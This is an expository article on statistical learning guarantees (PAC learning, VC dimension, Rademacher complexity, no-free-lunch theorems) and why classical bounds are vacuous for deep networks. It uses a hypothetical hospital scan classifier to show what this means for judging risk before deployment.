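# Missing learning guarantees for deep neural networks and what they mean for judging risk in advance

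## Training, error and prior risk assessment

A deep neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from examples. Engineers fix its general form, and an automatic procedure then adjusts the numbers inside it, often millions or billions of them, until its answers on the examples are good. Statistical learning theory is the branch of mathematics that studies whether its answers on new cases will also be good. The theory's central results are learning guarantees, which are theorems that limit how far a system's error on new cases can exceed its error on the examples, given the number of examples. For deep networks of the size people use in practice, the classical theorems give no usable limit. This makes it harder to judge, before such a system is put to use, how likely it is to do harm because it had too few examples.

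A hypothetical hospital wants a network that flags a dangerous condition present in 1 of every 200 scans. It has 10,000 training scans, each of which a radiologist has labelled "condition" or "clear", and keeps another 2,000 labelled scans for testing. If the scans are chosen at random, about 50 of the training scans will show the condition (usually between 36 and 64), as will about 10 of the test scans (usually between 4 and 16). The hospital therefore has only about 60 examples of the condition among its 12,000 labelled scans.

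### Fitting a network to examples

The smallest part of a network is the neuron. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2024) defines it as a unit that multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. A popular choice for this function turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The hospital's network takes the brightness values of a scan and outputs a score between 0 and 1, which the radiologist can read as the probability that the condition is present. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, and changing them can change the score for the same scan.

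Training searches for parameters that make the network's scores agree with the radiologists' labels, using a measure of disagreement called the loss. The simplest is the 0-1 loss, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. It works well for counting mistakes after training but is a poor guide for the search, because a tiny change in one weight nearly always leaves every answer, and therefore the count, unchanged. Engineers therefore train with a smoother loss, commonly the cross-entropy. For a scan that shows the condition, this is the negative natural logarithm of the score, so a score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, while a score of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6.

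The average loss over the training examples is the training error. For $m$ examples, with inputs $x_i$, labels $y_i$, loss $L$ and a network $f_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$, it is

$$\text{training error} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big).$$

The standard way to make it small is gradient descent. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per parameter, and each slope gives the rate at which the training error would rise if that parameter went up slightly. The recipe in *Learning Without Training* (2026) is to start from an initial guess at the parameters and move them by some step size in the direction opposite to the gradient. Then one computes the gradient again at the new place and repeats:

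$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \,\nabla_\theta(\text{training error}),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, or learning rate. An algorithm called backpropagation makes the slopes cheap to compute even for very large networks. In the usual variant, stochastic gradient descent, each step uses only a small random batch of the examples, which gives a noisy but much cheaper estimate of the slopes.

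There is no general guarantee that gradient descent will reach the lowest possible training error. Berner, Grohs and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* that it may stop at a local minimum, where the error is lower than at nearby points but higher than the lowest possible value. In practice, it often finds good parameters anyway. The missing guarantee is the lesser worry for the hospital, since it can read off the training error as soon as training ends.

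### Error on new cases

The hospital already knows the right answers for its 10,000 training scans. It wants the network for next year's patients. The quantity that matters is therefore the true error, the expected loss on a new case from the same source as the training data:

$$\text{true error} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(f_\theta(x),\,y)\big],$$

where $D$ is the distribution, unknown to everybody, from which the cases come. With the 0-1 loss, the true error is simply the probability that the network gets a new scan wrong. The generalization gap is the true error minus the training error. A network overfits when the gap is large: it has matched the particular scans it trained on without picking up what distinguishes sick patients from healthy ones. (Names vary a good deal between authors. Petersen and Zech use "generalization error" for the gap, while in *Learning Without Training*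 the same phrase means the true error itself.)

Neural networks can easily overfit. Berner and colleagues show that a network with a single hidden layer can fit any set of labels exactly if the layer has at least as many neurons as there are examples and no two inputs are identical. A layer of 10,000 neurons is therefore enough for the hospital's training scans. Even if somebody had labelled them by tossing a coin, some choice of parameters would fit every training label, and the network would still be wrong on half of all new scans labelled the same way. The training error is known right after training, but a low value is by itself very weak evidence that the network will do well on new scans.

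Drawing conclusions about new cases from old ones requires assuming a link between them. The usual link is the i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") assumption, under which all cases, in training and in use, come independently from one fixed distribution. Petersen and Zech concede in a footnote that independence typically fails in practice. It would fail in the hospital if some patients had several scans each, and the distribution would not stay fixed if the hospital bought a different scanner.

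Even where the assumption holds, the true error is an average, weighted by how often each kind of case occurs. The same textbook gives the example of someone who rates coffees in order to predict the quality of untasted ones, but never buys coffee that costs less than one euro. The predictor cannot learn about cheap coffee, but this hardly matters because its owner will continue to avoid it. A low average error is less reassuring in a hospital, where a condition can be so rare that it barely affects the average, even if detecting it is the predictor's main purpose.

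If 50 of 10,000 scans come from sick patients, a network that answers "clear" to every scan is useless, yet its error is only 0.5 percent. Doctors would prefer a network that finds 45 of the 50 sick patients and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the healthy ones, even though it makes about 105 mistakes, roughly double the error.

Learning theorists call the true error "risk" and the training error "empirical risk", but neither term has much to do with danger. In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, Varshney (2016) objected that the losses in these formulas are abstract distances between a prediction and a correct value, whereas safety concerns effects on people that are bad enough to count as harm. He contrasted medical diagnosis, where safety matters, with choosing a compression level for streaming video, where average loss may be enough. He also noted that a system in use meets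 only a finite number of cases, so its results can differ from the average. If a small clinic sees two patients with a condition in a year, a network that misses 10 percent of such patients in the long run will miss none, one or both of them.

From here on, "risk" means the chance of harm. This is close to its meaning in risk management, where risk is commonly calculated by multiplying the likelihood of an event by its severity. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives this rule in its *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025).

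### Too little data, and troubles that resemble it

A data-quantity problem is error caused by too few examples, either in total or of a kind that matters. If the hospital could reduce the error by collecting many more scans from the same source, labelling them in the same way and training again, the shortage was at least part of the cause.

The simplest case is having too few examples in total. With 200 scans instead of 10,000, the hospital would expect only one to show the condition, and it would also have few scans of healthy patients.

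A large dataset can still contain too few examples of a rare kind of case, or of one group of people. The hospital's 9,950 or so clear scans are a decent sample of healthy patients, but its 50 others have to cover every way in which the condition can appear. If one sick patient in 25 has an unusual form of it, the training set should contain about two such scans, with roughly one chance in seven that it contains none. The test set will contain none about two times in three, so the hospital could easily approve the network without testing it on that form. Varshney described the extreme case, a region of possible inputs so improbable that no training example falls in it. The system's behavior there depends entirely on the learning method's built-in assumptions, because there are no data to correct them.

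A dataset can also be too small for the model's flexibility. Ten thousand scans may be plenty for a model with ten adjustable parameters and far too few for one with ten million. The EDPS describes overfitting in terms of either an overly complex system or a dataset that "does not have the right minimum size". It attaches no figure to that phrase, and a general one could hardly exist, because the right minimum depends on the model and the task. Unlike the other forms of data shortage, this one can be remedied by simplifying the model without changing the data. It is also the hardest to diagnose in deep networks, because many of them predict well despite having more parameters than training examples.

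Wrong labels are a different problem: the EDPS warns that a program trained on mislabelled images will reproduce the mislabelling. If the hospital's radiologists consistently mistake a harmless shadow for the condition, a program trained on 100,000 of their labelled scans will learn the same mistake as one trained on 10,000, only more firmly. Random labelling errors are less serious because their effect shrinks as the number of scans grows.

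Distribution shift is another problem that more of the same data will not fix. It occurs when the cases a system meets in use differ from those in its training or test data. After the hospital changes its scanner, for example, more images from the old one help little. Varshney counted distribution shift among the uncertainties most relevant to safety, partly because the people who build a system may not know which distribution their samples came from.

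Distribution shift and a shortage of data are not always clearly distinct. The EDPS gives the example of a healthcare system trained mostly on data from urban hospitals that performs worse in rural areas. For example, 300 of the 10,000 training scans might come from rural patients, and one or two of those might show the condition. If rural patients will also be 3 percent of the people the hospital scans next year, the distribution has not shifted. The network has seen too few sick rural patients, and more scans from the same source would slowly correct this. If the hospital lends the network to a rural clinic, the rural share rises from 3 percent to 100 percent, and the problem becomes distribution shift. The network, the gap in its training data and its mistakes on any given rural patient are the same in both cases.

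It seems best to call the problem a shortage where the mix of patients stays the same and a shift where it changes. The difference matters to anyone relying on a theorem, because a guarantee under the i.i.d. assumption applies to the hospital but not to the clinic. Even in the hospital the guarantee offers little protection, since missing every sick rural patient adds only about 1.5 mistakes per 10,000 scans to the network's true error.

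### The stages of assessment

A prior risk assessment is a judgement of likely harm made before a system is used and, if possible, before it is trained. Its timing limits how good it can be. The EDPS divides the life of an AI system into nine phases, from inception to retirement, but four moments are enough for the question of missing data.

| Stage | What the hospital has to go on | What it can still change |
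|---|---|---|
| Before data collection | The purpose, the rate of 1 in 200, the planned number of scans and type of network | Everything, including whether to build the network at all |
| After training | The network itself and its training error on 10,000 scans | The network, easily; the data, at the price of another round of labelling |
| After testing | The network's answers on 2,000 scans that played no part in training | Whether, and for which patients, to use it |
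| In use | What happened to real patients, where follow-up brings it to light | Restriction or withdrawal, after any harm already done |

Strictly speaking, the information in the last row comes too late for a prior assessment of this network, but it can inform the assessment of the next one.

A sound judgement would be more useful in the first row than in any other. A hospital that knew at the outset that 50 sick patients were too few could pool scans with other hospitals, choose a simpler method, narrow the task or drop the idea. Once radiologists have labelled 12,000 scans, the hospital has spent the money and is under some pressure to use the result. Once doctors rely on the network, the hospital discovers the problem when sick patients are missed, and withdrawing the network means rebuilding the routine that depends on it. The EDPS therefore tells EU institutions that buy AI systems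 to evaluate the risk before they commit any budget.

But on that first day, the hospital would struggle to apply the formula of likelihood times severity. It knows the severity, because its doctors know what happens to a patient whose condition goes unnoticed. The likelihood depends on how often the network will miss the condition, and there is no network yet, nor a single labelled scan. The EDPS leaves this estimate to each organisation, because likelihood depends too much on the particular use. Its list of the phases to which the risk of overfitting applies starts with data acquisition and leaves out inception.

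A numerical estimate of the likelihood at that point would have to come either from experience with similar systems or from a general law. A learning guarantee is a law of this kind, which sets an upper limit on the error on new cases, given the number of training examples and the type of learning method.

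## What a learning guarantee promises

The usual form of a learning guarantee is more than forty years old. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, treated learning as acquiring knowledge without explicit programming, and asked which concepts a machine could learn from examples in a reasonable number of steps. He did not require the machine to succeed every time or to find perfect rules. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, explain why neither can be required. Training examples arrive at random, so there is always some chance of an unhelpful set, such as the same scan repeated many times. Even a typical set is finite and misses some details of its source. The most one can ask is that the learner will probably find a rule that is approximately correct, which is why this is called "probably approximately correct", or PAC, learning.

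### The definition, piece by piece

A learning method chooses from a hypothesis class, which is the set of all rules it could return. Write $H$ for the class, $n$ for the number of training examples and $A(S)$ for the rule that a method $A$ returns after training on a sample $S$. In the version now standard in textbooks, $H$ is PAC learnable if some method $A$ meets the following condition. For all $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ between 0 and 1 there is a number $n_0$ such that, for every distribution $D$ and every $n \geq n_0$,

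$$\Pr_{S\sim D^n}\Big[\,\text{true error of } A(S)\;\le\;\min_{h\in H}\,(\text{true error of } h)+\varepsilon\,\Big]\;\ge\;1-\delta.$$

The user picks the two tolerances, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. The hospital might accept a rule whose true error is up to 5 percentage points above that of the best rule in the class ($\varepsilon = 0.05$), and a 5 percent chance of missing that target ($\delta = 0.05$). The sample complexity of the class is the smallest $n_0$ for which the guarantee holds at a given pair of tolerances.

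The quantifier for $n_0$ comes before the one for the distribution $D$, so the same number of examples has to suffice for every hospital, scanner and mix of patients. A hospital can therefore use the guarantee without knowing $D$, but $n_0$ has to be large enough for the hardest possible distribution, even if the hospital's own patients are far easier to classify. The guarantee still holds only under the i.i.d. assumption.

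The probability $1-\delta$ is taken over random draws of the training scans. If $\delta = 0.05$ and 100 hospitals each drew their own scans and trained in the same way, we would expect at least 95 of them to get a rule within $\varepsilon$ of the best. $1-\delta$ is not the probability that the rule is right about a particular patient, which depends on the rule's true error.

Valiant's original definition was stricter in some ways. *A theory of the learnable* (2018), a summary of his paper, states it with one parameter, $h$, instead of the two tolerances. The method must succeed with probability at least $1-1/h$, and the program it finds may miss positive cases with a total probability of at most $1/h$ but must never raise a false alarm. The method must also run in a reasonable time. Above all, Valiant assumed that some program in the class makes no mistakes. A hospital cannot assume this,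 because one patient may have the condition while another with a nearly identical scan does not. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David credit David Haussler with the "agnostic" version above, which drops the assumption and compares the learner with the best rule available.

### Deriving a number by counting rules

The easiest class to analyse is a finite one. Suppose the hospital tries a simple scoring rule before the neural network. Software reduces each scan to 20 measurements, such as the brightness of certain regions. The rule multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds the results and flags the scan if the total is above zero. Each weight takes up 8 bits, so it can have 256 values. That makes $256^{20} = 2^{160}$ possible rules, or about $1.5 \times 10^{48}$.

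Take one of these rules and fix it before looking at any scans. Each training scan then works like the toss of a biased coin that lands on "mistake" with a probability equal to the rule's true error, and the training error is the share of mistakes in $n$ tosses. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far such a share is likely to stray from the underlying probability:

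$$\Pr\big[\,|\text{true error}-\text{training error}|>\varepsilon\,\big]\;\le\;2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

With 10,000 scans, the training error of a fixed rule is within 1.4 percentage points of its true error with at least 95 percent probability.

Training, however, chooses the rule using these same scans. It searches the class for a rule that makes few mistakes on them, which favours rules that happen to look better than they are. Someone who tosses a fair coin ten times will hardly ever get ten heads. But if 1,000 people each do it, the chance that at least one gets ten heads is about 62 percent, and that result would not show that the person's coin is special.

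The remedy is to require that no rule in the class be misleading. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, a fact called the union bound. Summing Hoeffding's limit over all the rules gives

$$\Pr\big[\,\text{some rule in } H \text{ has a gap above } \varepsilon\,\big]\;\le\;|H|\cdot 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2},$$

where $|H|$ is the number of rules. Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ yields the guarantee. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every rule in the class satisfies

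$$|\text{true error}-\text{training error}|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{\ln|H|+\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Theorists call this uniform convergence because the two errors are close for all the rules at once, including whichever one training selects.

For the scoring rule, $\ln|H|$ is $160 \times \ln 2$, or about 110.9. At 95 percent confidence, $\ln(2/\delta)$ is $\ln 40$, or about 3.7. Dividing their sum by 20,000 and taking the square root gives 0.076, so the true error can exceed the training error by at most about 7.6 points. Solving the formula for $n$ shows that about 23,000 scans are enough to limit this gap to at most 5 points, and about 573,000 to at most 1 point. Halving the limit always takes four times as many scans.

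Everything that goes into this calculation is known before the hospital has collected a single scan. Its engineers decide the format of the rule, its budget determines the number of scans, and the level of confidence is a matter of choice. The bound therefore belongs to the earliest stage of assessment, when the hospital can still change the whole plan. It can also compare plans:

| Plan | Largest gap with 10,000 scans | Scans that suffice for a gap of 5 points |
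|---|---|---|
| One rule, fixed in advance | 1.4 points | 740 |
| 20 weights of 8 bits, 95 percent confidence | 7.6 points | 22,900 |
| 20 weights of 8 bits, 99.9 percent confidence | 7.7 points | 23,700 |
| 40 weights of 8 bits, 95 percent confidence | 10.6 points | 45,100 |
| 20 weights of 64 bits, 95 percent confidence | 21.1 points | 178,200 |

Cutting the chance of an unlucky sample from 1 in 20 to 1 in 1,000 hardly changes the bound, but a more flexible model needs more data to get the same guarantee.

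Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David also derive a sharper bound for a rule that makes no mistakes in training. A rule with a true error above $\varepsilon$ gets any one random scan right with probability less than $1-\varepsilon$, and all $n$ of them with probability less than $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon n}$. The union bound then limits the true error to

$$\frac{\ln|H|+\ln(1/\delta)}{n},$$

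without the square root. With 10,000 scans this is about 1.1 percent instead of 7.6. The hospital can do this sum in advance too, but it learns only after training whether it may use the result.

### Classes with infinitely many rules

In the last row of the table, storing the weights in 64 bits instead of 8 nearly triples the bound, although it hardly makes the scoring rule more capable. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David recommend counting bits as a rough estimate for practical use, since every rule in a computer has finitely many settings, but they concede that the result depends on how the machine represents numbers. If the weights have unlimited precision, the class is infinite and the formula gives no bound.

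The solution is to count labellings instead of rules. Two rules that give the same answers on all the scans in question make the same errors on them, so they need to be counted only once. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis turned this idea into a theory around 1970. A class of rules shatters a set of scans if, for every way of labelling them, it contains a rule that gives exactly those labels. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, is the size of the largest set the class shatters.

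Suppose each scan has only two measurements, so it can be plotted as a point, and each rule is a straight line with "condition" on one side and "clear" on the other. Three points in a triangle have eight possible labellings, and a line can produce each of them. No set of four points allows every labelling. If the points form a square, for example, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other. The VC dimension of straight lines is therefore 3. The VC dimension of the hospital's scoring rule, which has 20 weights, is at most 20, whether the weights have 8 bits, 64 bits or unlimited precision.

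A finite VC dimension helps because it severely limits the number of labellings a class can produce on a large set. There are $2^{10{,}000}$ ways to label 10,000 scans, a number with 3,011 digits, but a class of VC dimension 20 can produce fewer than $10^{63}$ of them. A somewhat more elaborate version of the union bound then applies to this smaller number, even if the class is infinite.

The main theorem of the field goes further. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, presents it as an equivalence: a class of yes-or-no rules is PAC learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite, and the same condition is necessary and sufficient for uniform convergence. The sample complexity lies between two constant multiples of

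$$\frac{\text{VC dimension}+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The lower limit matters as much as the upper one, because no learning method can succeed with much less data on the worst distribution. A method may well need less on a particular distribution, and Sterkenburg mentions experiments from 1992 in which much smaller samples were enough.

VC dimension often rises with the number of adjustable parameters, but not always. Sterkenburg repeats a standard counterexample, the class of sine curves $\sin(\alpha x)$, whose only parameter is $\alpha$. One can fit any labelling of any number of suitably placed points by making the wave oscillate fast enough, so the class has infinite VC dimension. A parameter count alone is therefore a poor guide to how much data a method needs.

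Rademacher complexity measures flexibility on the scans that the hospital actually has. Replace the labels with coin tosses, written as $+1$ and $-1$, find the rule in the class that matches them best, and average its success over many rounds of tossing:

$$R_S(H)=\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\left[\max_{h\in H}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i\,h(x_i)\right],$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the toss for scan $x_i$ and $h(x_i)$ is the rule's answer, also $+1$ or $-1$. Since coin tosses contain nothing to learn, any success beyond half the labels comes from flexibility alone. If the best rule matches 60 percent of the tosses on average, $R_S(H)$ is 0.2. A standard theorem then limits the amount by which true error exceeds training error to $R_S(H)$ plus $3\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$, which for 10,000 scans at 95 percent confidence makes 20 points plus about 4. A class that can match every sequence of tosses has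 a complexity of 1, and its bound is vacuous: it is valid but rules nothing out.

Because this measure uses the actual data, it can give better bounds than VC dimension, which has to allow for the worst possible set of scans. The hospital has to wait until it has the scans to compute the bound, but it doesn't need the radiologists' labels, so it could still do this before paying for the labelling.

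### From a small gap to a good rule

A guarantee describes a method before it has seen any data, while an estimate, such as the share of mistakes on the 2,000 test scans, describes the particular rule the method produced. Sterkenburg warns against reading the guarantee as an estimate and concluding that this rule has a 95 percent chance of being within 7.6 points. Once the hospital has drawn its scans, they are either representative or not, and the hospital strictly knows only that a usually reliable method selected its rule.

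*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, 2026), a sequel under the same main title, describes two ways of getting from one to the other, both familiar from twentieth-century statistics. Following Ronald Fisher, the hospital can reason that either the two errors are close or something exceptional has happened, and dismiss the exceptional case. Following Jerzy Neyman, it can adopt a policy of always acting on such bounds, knowing that they will fail at most 5 percent of the time. Both approaches are reasonable, but each takes a step that is not part of the theorem. Neyman's approach suits a regulator who oversees hundreds of systems better than a hospital that will build only one.

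A small gap is also no promise of a low error. A class that contains a single rule, "flag every scan", has the smallest gap of any plan in the table, 1.4 points, and a true error of 99.5 percent. To get from the gap to the quality of the chosen rule, suppose that uniform convergence holds with gap $\varepsilon$. Let $\hat h$ be the rule with the lowest training error and $h^*$ the rule with the lowest true error. Then

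$$\text{true}(\hat h)\le\text{training}(\hat h)+\varepsilon\le\text{training}(h^*)+\varepsilon\le\text{true}(h^*)+2\varepsilon.$$

The middle step holds because no rule has a lower training error than $\hat h$. With 10,000 scans, the error rate of the scoring rule the hospital selects is therefore at most about 15 percentage points higher than that of the best of the $2^{160}$ rules. The derivation doesn't limit how high the best rule's error rate can be. The guarantee would hold even if the 20 measurements had nothing to do with the condition and every rule were useless.

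Sterkenburg treats the first inequality and the whole chain as separate benefits. He calls the first inequality a "what-you-see-is-what-you-get" bound and the whole chain a reliability bound, a label he takes from Gilbert Harman and Sanjeev Kulkarni's book *Reliable Reasoning*. The first bound is useful even when the class is a bad one, because a high training error will probably reveal the problem, but the reliability bound is of little use unless the class contains a good rule. Enlarging the class makes it more likely to contain one but also increases the gap, so the hospital has to balance the two. The theory quantifies only the gap, so people who know about scans have to judge how good the best rule in the class is likely to be.

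The guarantee's largest limitation for the hospital is that it covers only the average error. Missing every sick patient would add just half a percentage point to that average, while the general bound allows a gap of 7.6 points, about fifteen times as much. Even the sharper bound of 1.1 percent, for a rule that makes no mistakes in training, would allow the rule to miss every sick patient in the following year. The hospital would need about 2.3 million scans to bring the general bound down to half a point.

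The hospital could instead apply the formula to sick patients alone, treating their scans as a separate sample. The error is then the share of sick patients that the rule misses, which is what the doctors care about. But $n$ falls from 10,000 to about 50, and the bound rises to 107 points, which is vacuous because the error cannot exceed 100 percent. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 7.6 points for sick patients would take 10,000 of them, and thus some 2 million scans. The same guarantee for an unusual form of the condition that affects one sick patient in 25 would take 50 million scans. The hospital could work out these discouraging numbers on the first day and correctly conclude that its data cannot support this kind of guarantee for the cases that matter most. The numbers also don't apply to individual patients, since a rule with a 10 percent miss rate might miss one patient in ten at random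 or always miss the same identifiable tenth.

### No free lunch

All these results depend on a class that somebody chose. The choice can't be avoided by using a learner that succeeds at every task given enough examples, because the no-free-lunch theorems show that no such learner can exist. David Wolpert published the first of these theorems in the 1990s, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) illustrate them with bowls of oatmeal in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*.

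A bowl of food is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl. Each kind is either tasty or not. A learner has tried six kinds and has to predict whether the other two are tasty, which leaves four possible combinations of answers. Whatever it predicts, it will be right about both kinds in one combination, right about only one kind in two, and wrong about both in one. If the combinations are equally likely, every learner has an average error of one half on the untried kinds. A learner that expects new bowls to resemble old ones does no better than one that expects the opposite. Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average.

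The weak point is the assumption that all combinations are equally likely. Early critics of Wolpert pointed out, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree, that this amounts to assuming a world in which learning is impossible, since the tried bowls then carry no information about the untried ones. Wolpert answered that other weightings favour one algorithm as often as another, and that anyone who claims an advantage for a favourite algorithm has to show that the real world suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think he has the burden of proof backwards. They see no reason to believe that any probability distribution governs which learning problems the world contains, let alone a uniform one. Their objection seems right. The oatmeal calculation is correct, but it supports the equivalence of all algorithms only if one already accepts the equal weighting.

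Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove a version that needs no such weighting. If the number of training examples is less than half the number of possible inputs, then for every learner there is a distribution on which its expected true error is at least 25 percent, although another learner would make no mistakes on it. To prove this, they take $2n$ different inputs, all equally likely, and label them by tossing coins. With $n$ training examples, the learner sees at most half of the inputs. It can only guess the labels of the rest and is wrong half the time, so its error averages at least one quarter over all possible labellings. At least one labelling must therefore give an error at least as high as the average, and a learner that assumed this labelling from the start would make no mistakes.

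The condition on the number of examples is always met in practice. Even a black-and-white picture of 10 by 10 pixels has $2^{100}$ versions, and no hospital will collect half of them. The mathematics is also sound. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2026) writes out the textbook theorem in a formal language that lets a computer check each step. The result is what one would expect from VC dimension, because an unrestricted learner chooses from the class of all possible rules, which shatters every set of inputs and therefore has no guarantee.

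### Guarantees relative to a class

Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that the theorem is about learners whose only input is data. Many standard methods, such as choosing the rule with the lowest training error, also need a class of rules to choose from. We can fairly expect such a method to do well relative to the class it is given, and the finite-class bound shows that this one does. Sterkenburg and Grünwald compare it with the perverse method of choosing the rule with the *highest* training error. The same bound proves that the perverse method ends up close to the worst rule in the class, so it would be strange to call the two equally justified.

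The argument rescues the method but leaves the choice of class without support from the theorem, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit. Their answer draws on the debate over David Hume's eighteenth-century argument that nobody can justify inferences from past to future cases. Logic alone cannot justify them, because there is no contradiction in the future being different, and an appeal to experience already assumes that the future will resemble the past. Some later philosophers, among them Elliott Sober and Samir Okasha, replied that each inference needs only a local assumption about its own subject, which one can examine and dispute, rather than a general principle that nature is uniform. The hospital only has to assume that some weighted sum of these 20 measurements separates sick patients from healthy ones, and it can ask a radiologist whether that is plausible. The radiologist's opinion rests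 on earlier inferences, which need assumptions of their own, so the local view makes the question manageable for the hospital without refuting Hume.

Much of the dispute over simplicity can be settled in a similar way. Textbooks often cite Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations, and Sterkenburg defends a version of it for classes of rules. The guarantees are available only if the class is simple, in the sense of having a low VC dimension. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos had objected that such theorems apply only if one selects a small set of rules before looking at the data and one of them happens to fit. They don't show which set to select. Sterkenburg agrees, and claims only that people who already have good grounds for a restrictive assumption will gain by building it into the class. The hospital has to know more about its problem beforehand if it uses a smaller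 class.

The scoring rule fits this view well. Its designers choose the class openly, a radiologist can comment on it, and training only searches through it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that method and class are much harder to keep separate in deep learning. Engineers usually start from a very flexible, general-purpose network and arrive at a design largely by trial and error. Sterkenburg observes that the assumptions built into such designs are mostly poorly understood. A deep network must have some bias towards certain rules to predict new cases at all, but its engineers usually cannot write that bias down as a small class before training.

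## Why the classical bounds fail for deep networks

Suppose the hospital replaces its scoring rule of 20 weights with a small deep network that has one million parameters of 8 bits each. The finite-class bound still applies, because the network can take only $2^{8{,}000{,}000}$ different forms. The natural logarithm of that number is about 5.5 million, so with 10,000 scans and 95 percent confidence the largest gap is

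$$\sqrt{\frac{5{,}545{,}177+3.7}{20{,}000}}\approx 16.65.$$

The true error can therefore exceed the training error by at most 1,665 percentage points. This bound is correct but vacuous, because an error rate can never exceed 100 percent. To guarantee a gap of at most 5 points, the hospital would need about 1.1 billion scans, more than 100,000 times as many as it has.

| Model | Largest gap with 10,000 scans | Scans that suffice for a gap of 5 points |
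|---|---|---|
| 20 weights of 8 bits | 7.6 points | 22,900 |
| 3,600 parameters of 8 bits | 99.9 points | 4 million |
| 1 million parameters of 1 bit | 589 points | 139 million |
| 1 million parameters of 8 bits | 1,665 points | 1.1 billion |
| 1 billion parameters of 8 bits | 52,655 points | 1.1 trillion |

With 10,000 scans, the bound becomes vacuous at a little over 3,600 parameters. Coarser parameters don't help enough (third row). The sharper bound for a rule that makes no training mistakes is even worse here, at about 55,000 percent. The hospital can do all these calculations on the first day, but it learns nothing from them about how well the network will work.

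VC dimension, which counts labellings instead of rules, does not rescue the bound. The simple function that turns negative sums into zero is known as ReLU, and Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, studied networks built from it. For $W$ parameters and $L$ layers, they proved that the largest possible VC dimension lies between constant multiples of

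$$WL\log(W/L)\quad\text{and}\quad WL\log W.$$

For the scoring rule, the VC dimension was no larger than the number of weights. In deep networks it can be much larger than the number of parameters, and it grows with depth even if that number stays the same.

Their proof includes a recipe for building such networks. With 13 layers and exactly one million parameters, the recipe gives a VC dimension of at least 9,989,100. Each of 998,910 weights in the first layer stores ten labels as the binary digits of one number. An input selects one weight and one digit, and the remaining layers extract that digit. The VC dimension can exceed 8 million because some of the weights need more than 8 bits. For a gap of 5 points, the VC formula then requires about 4 billion examples, multiplied by a constant.

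Nobody would build this network to read scans, and ordinary training would be very unlikely to find such weights. If gradient descent reaches only a small and simple part of the class, a bound for that part might be useful even though the bound for the whole class is not.

### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this hope in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained several kinds of network on CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, once with the true labels and once with labels drawn at random. The images, networks and training settings stayed the same. Random labels have no relation to the images, so one would expect training to stall or at least slow down a great deal.

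It did neither. These are the error rates without any of the usual aids against overfitting, where "test" means images that played no part in training:

| Network | Parameters | True labels: training / test error | Random labels: training / test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1.65 million | 0% / 14.3% | 0% / 90.2% |
| AlexNet (small version) | 1.39 million | 0% / 23.9% | 0.2% / 90.1% |
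| Three plain layers of 512 neurons | 1.74 million | 0% / 47.6% | 0% / 89.5% |
| One plain layer of 512 neurons | 1.21 million | 0% / 49.5% | 0.7% / 89.4% |

The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly but learned nothing that carried over to new images, where their error was no better than the 90 percent expected from guessing among ten categories. Random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor. The networks also fitted images of pure noise. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 categories, a full-sized Inception network reproduced the random labels of 95.2 percent of about a million training images, although nobody had adjusted its settings for the task.

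A PAC guarantee has to hold for every distribution, including one in which the labels are random. Inception's gap on random labels was 90 points, so any such guarantee for this network, trained in this way on this many images, must allow a gap of about 90 points, even though the gap on the true labels was only 14. This is true however the guarantee measures the network's size or shape.

Rademacher complexity fails because it measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that for these networks it must be close to 1, its largest possible value. They raise a similar objection to uniform stability, which concerns the training method rather than the class and measures how much the result can change when one example is swapped for another. Uniform stability does not depend on the labels, so it cannot distinguish the run that generalized from the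 run that did not.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) presents the experiment as a failed prediction. If training effectively chose from a simple class, the gap between training error and true error would be small on random labels too. True error on random labels is bound to be high, so training error would also have been high, but it was close to zero. The networks still generalize well on real labels, and classical theory cannot explain how they do so without a simple class.

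Regularization, the collective name for methods that steer training away from overfitting, does not account for the small gap between training and test error either. Weight decay penalises large weights, and data augmentation adds altered copies of the training images. Using both reduced Inception's test error from 14.3 to 11 percent, a useful improvement but too small to explain why the network works. Most networks could still fit random labels with weight decay switched on, although AlexNet failed to converge. Zhang and colleagues concluded that regularization is neither necessary nor sufficient for a small gap.

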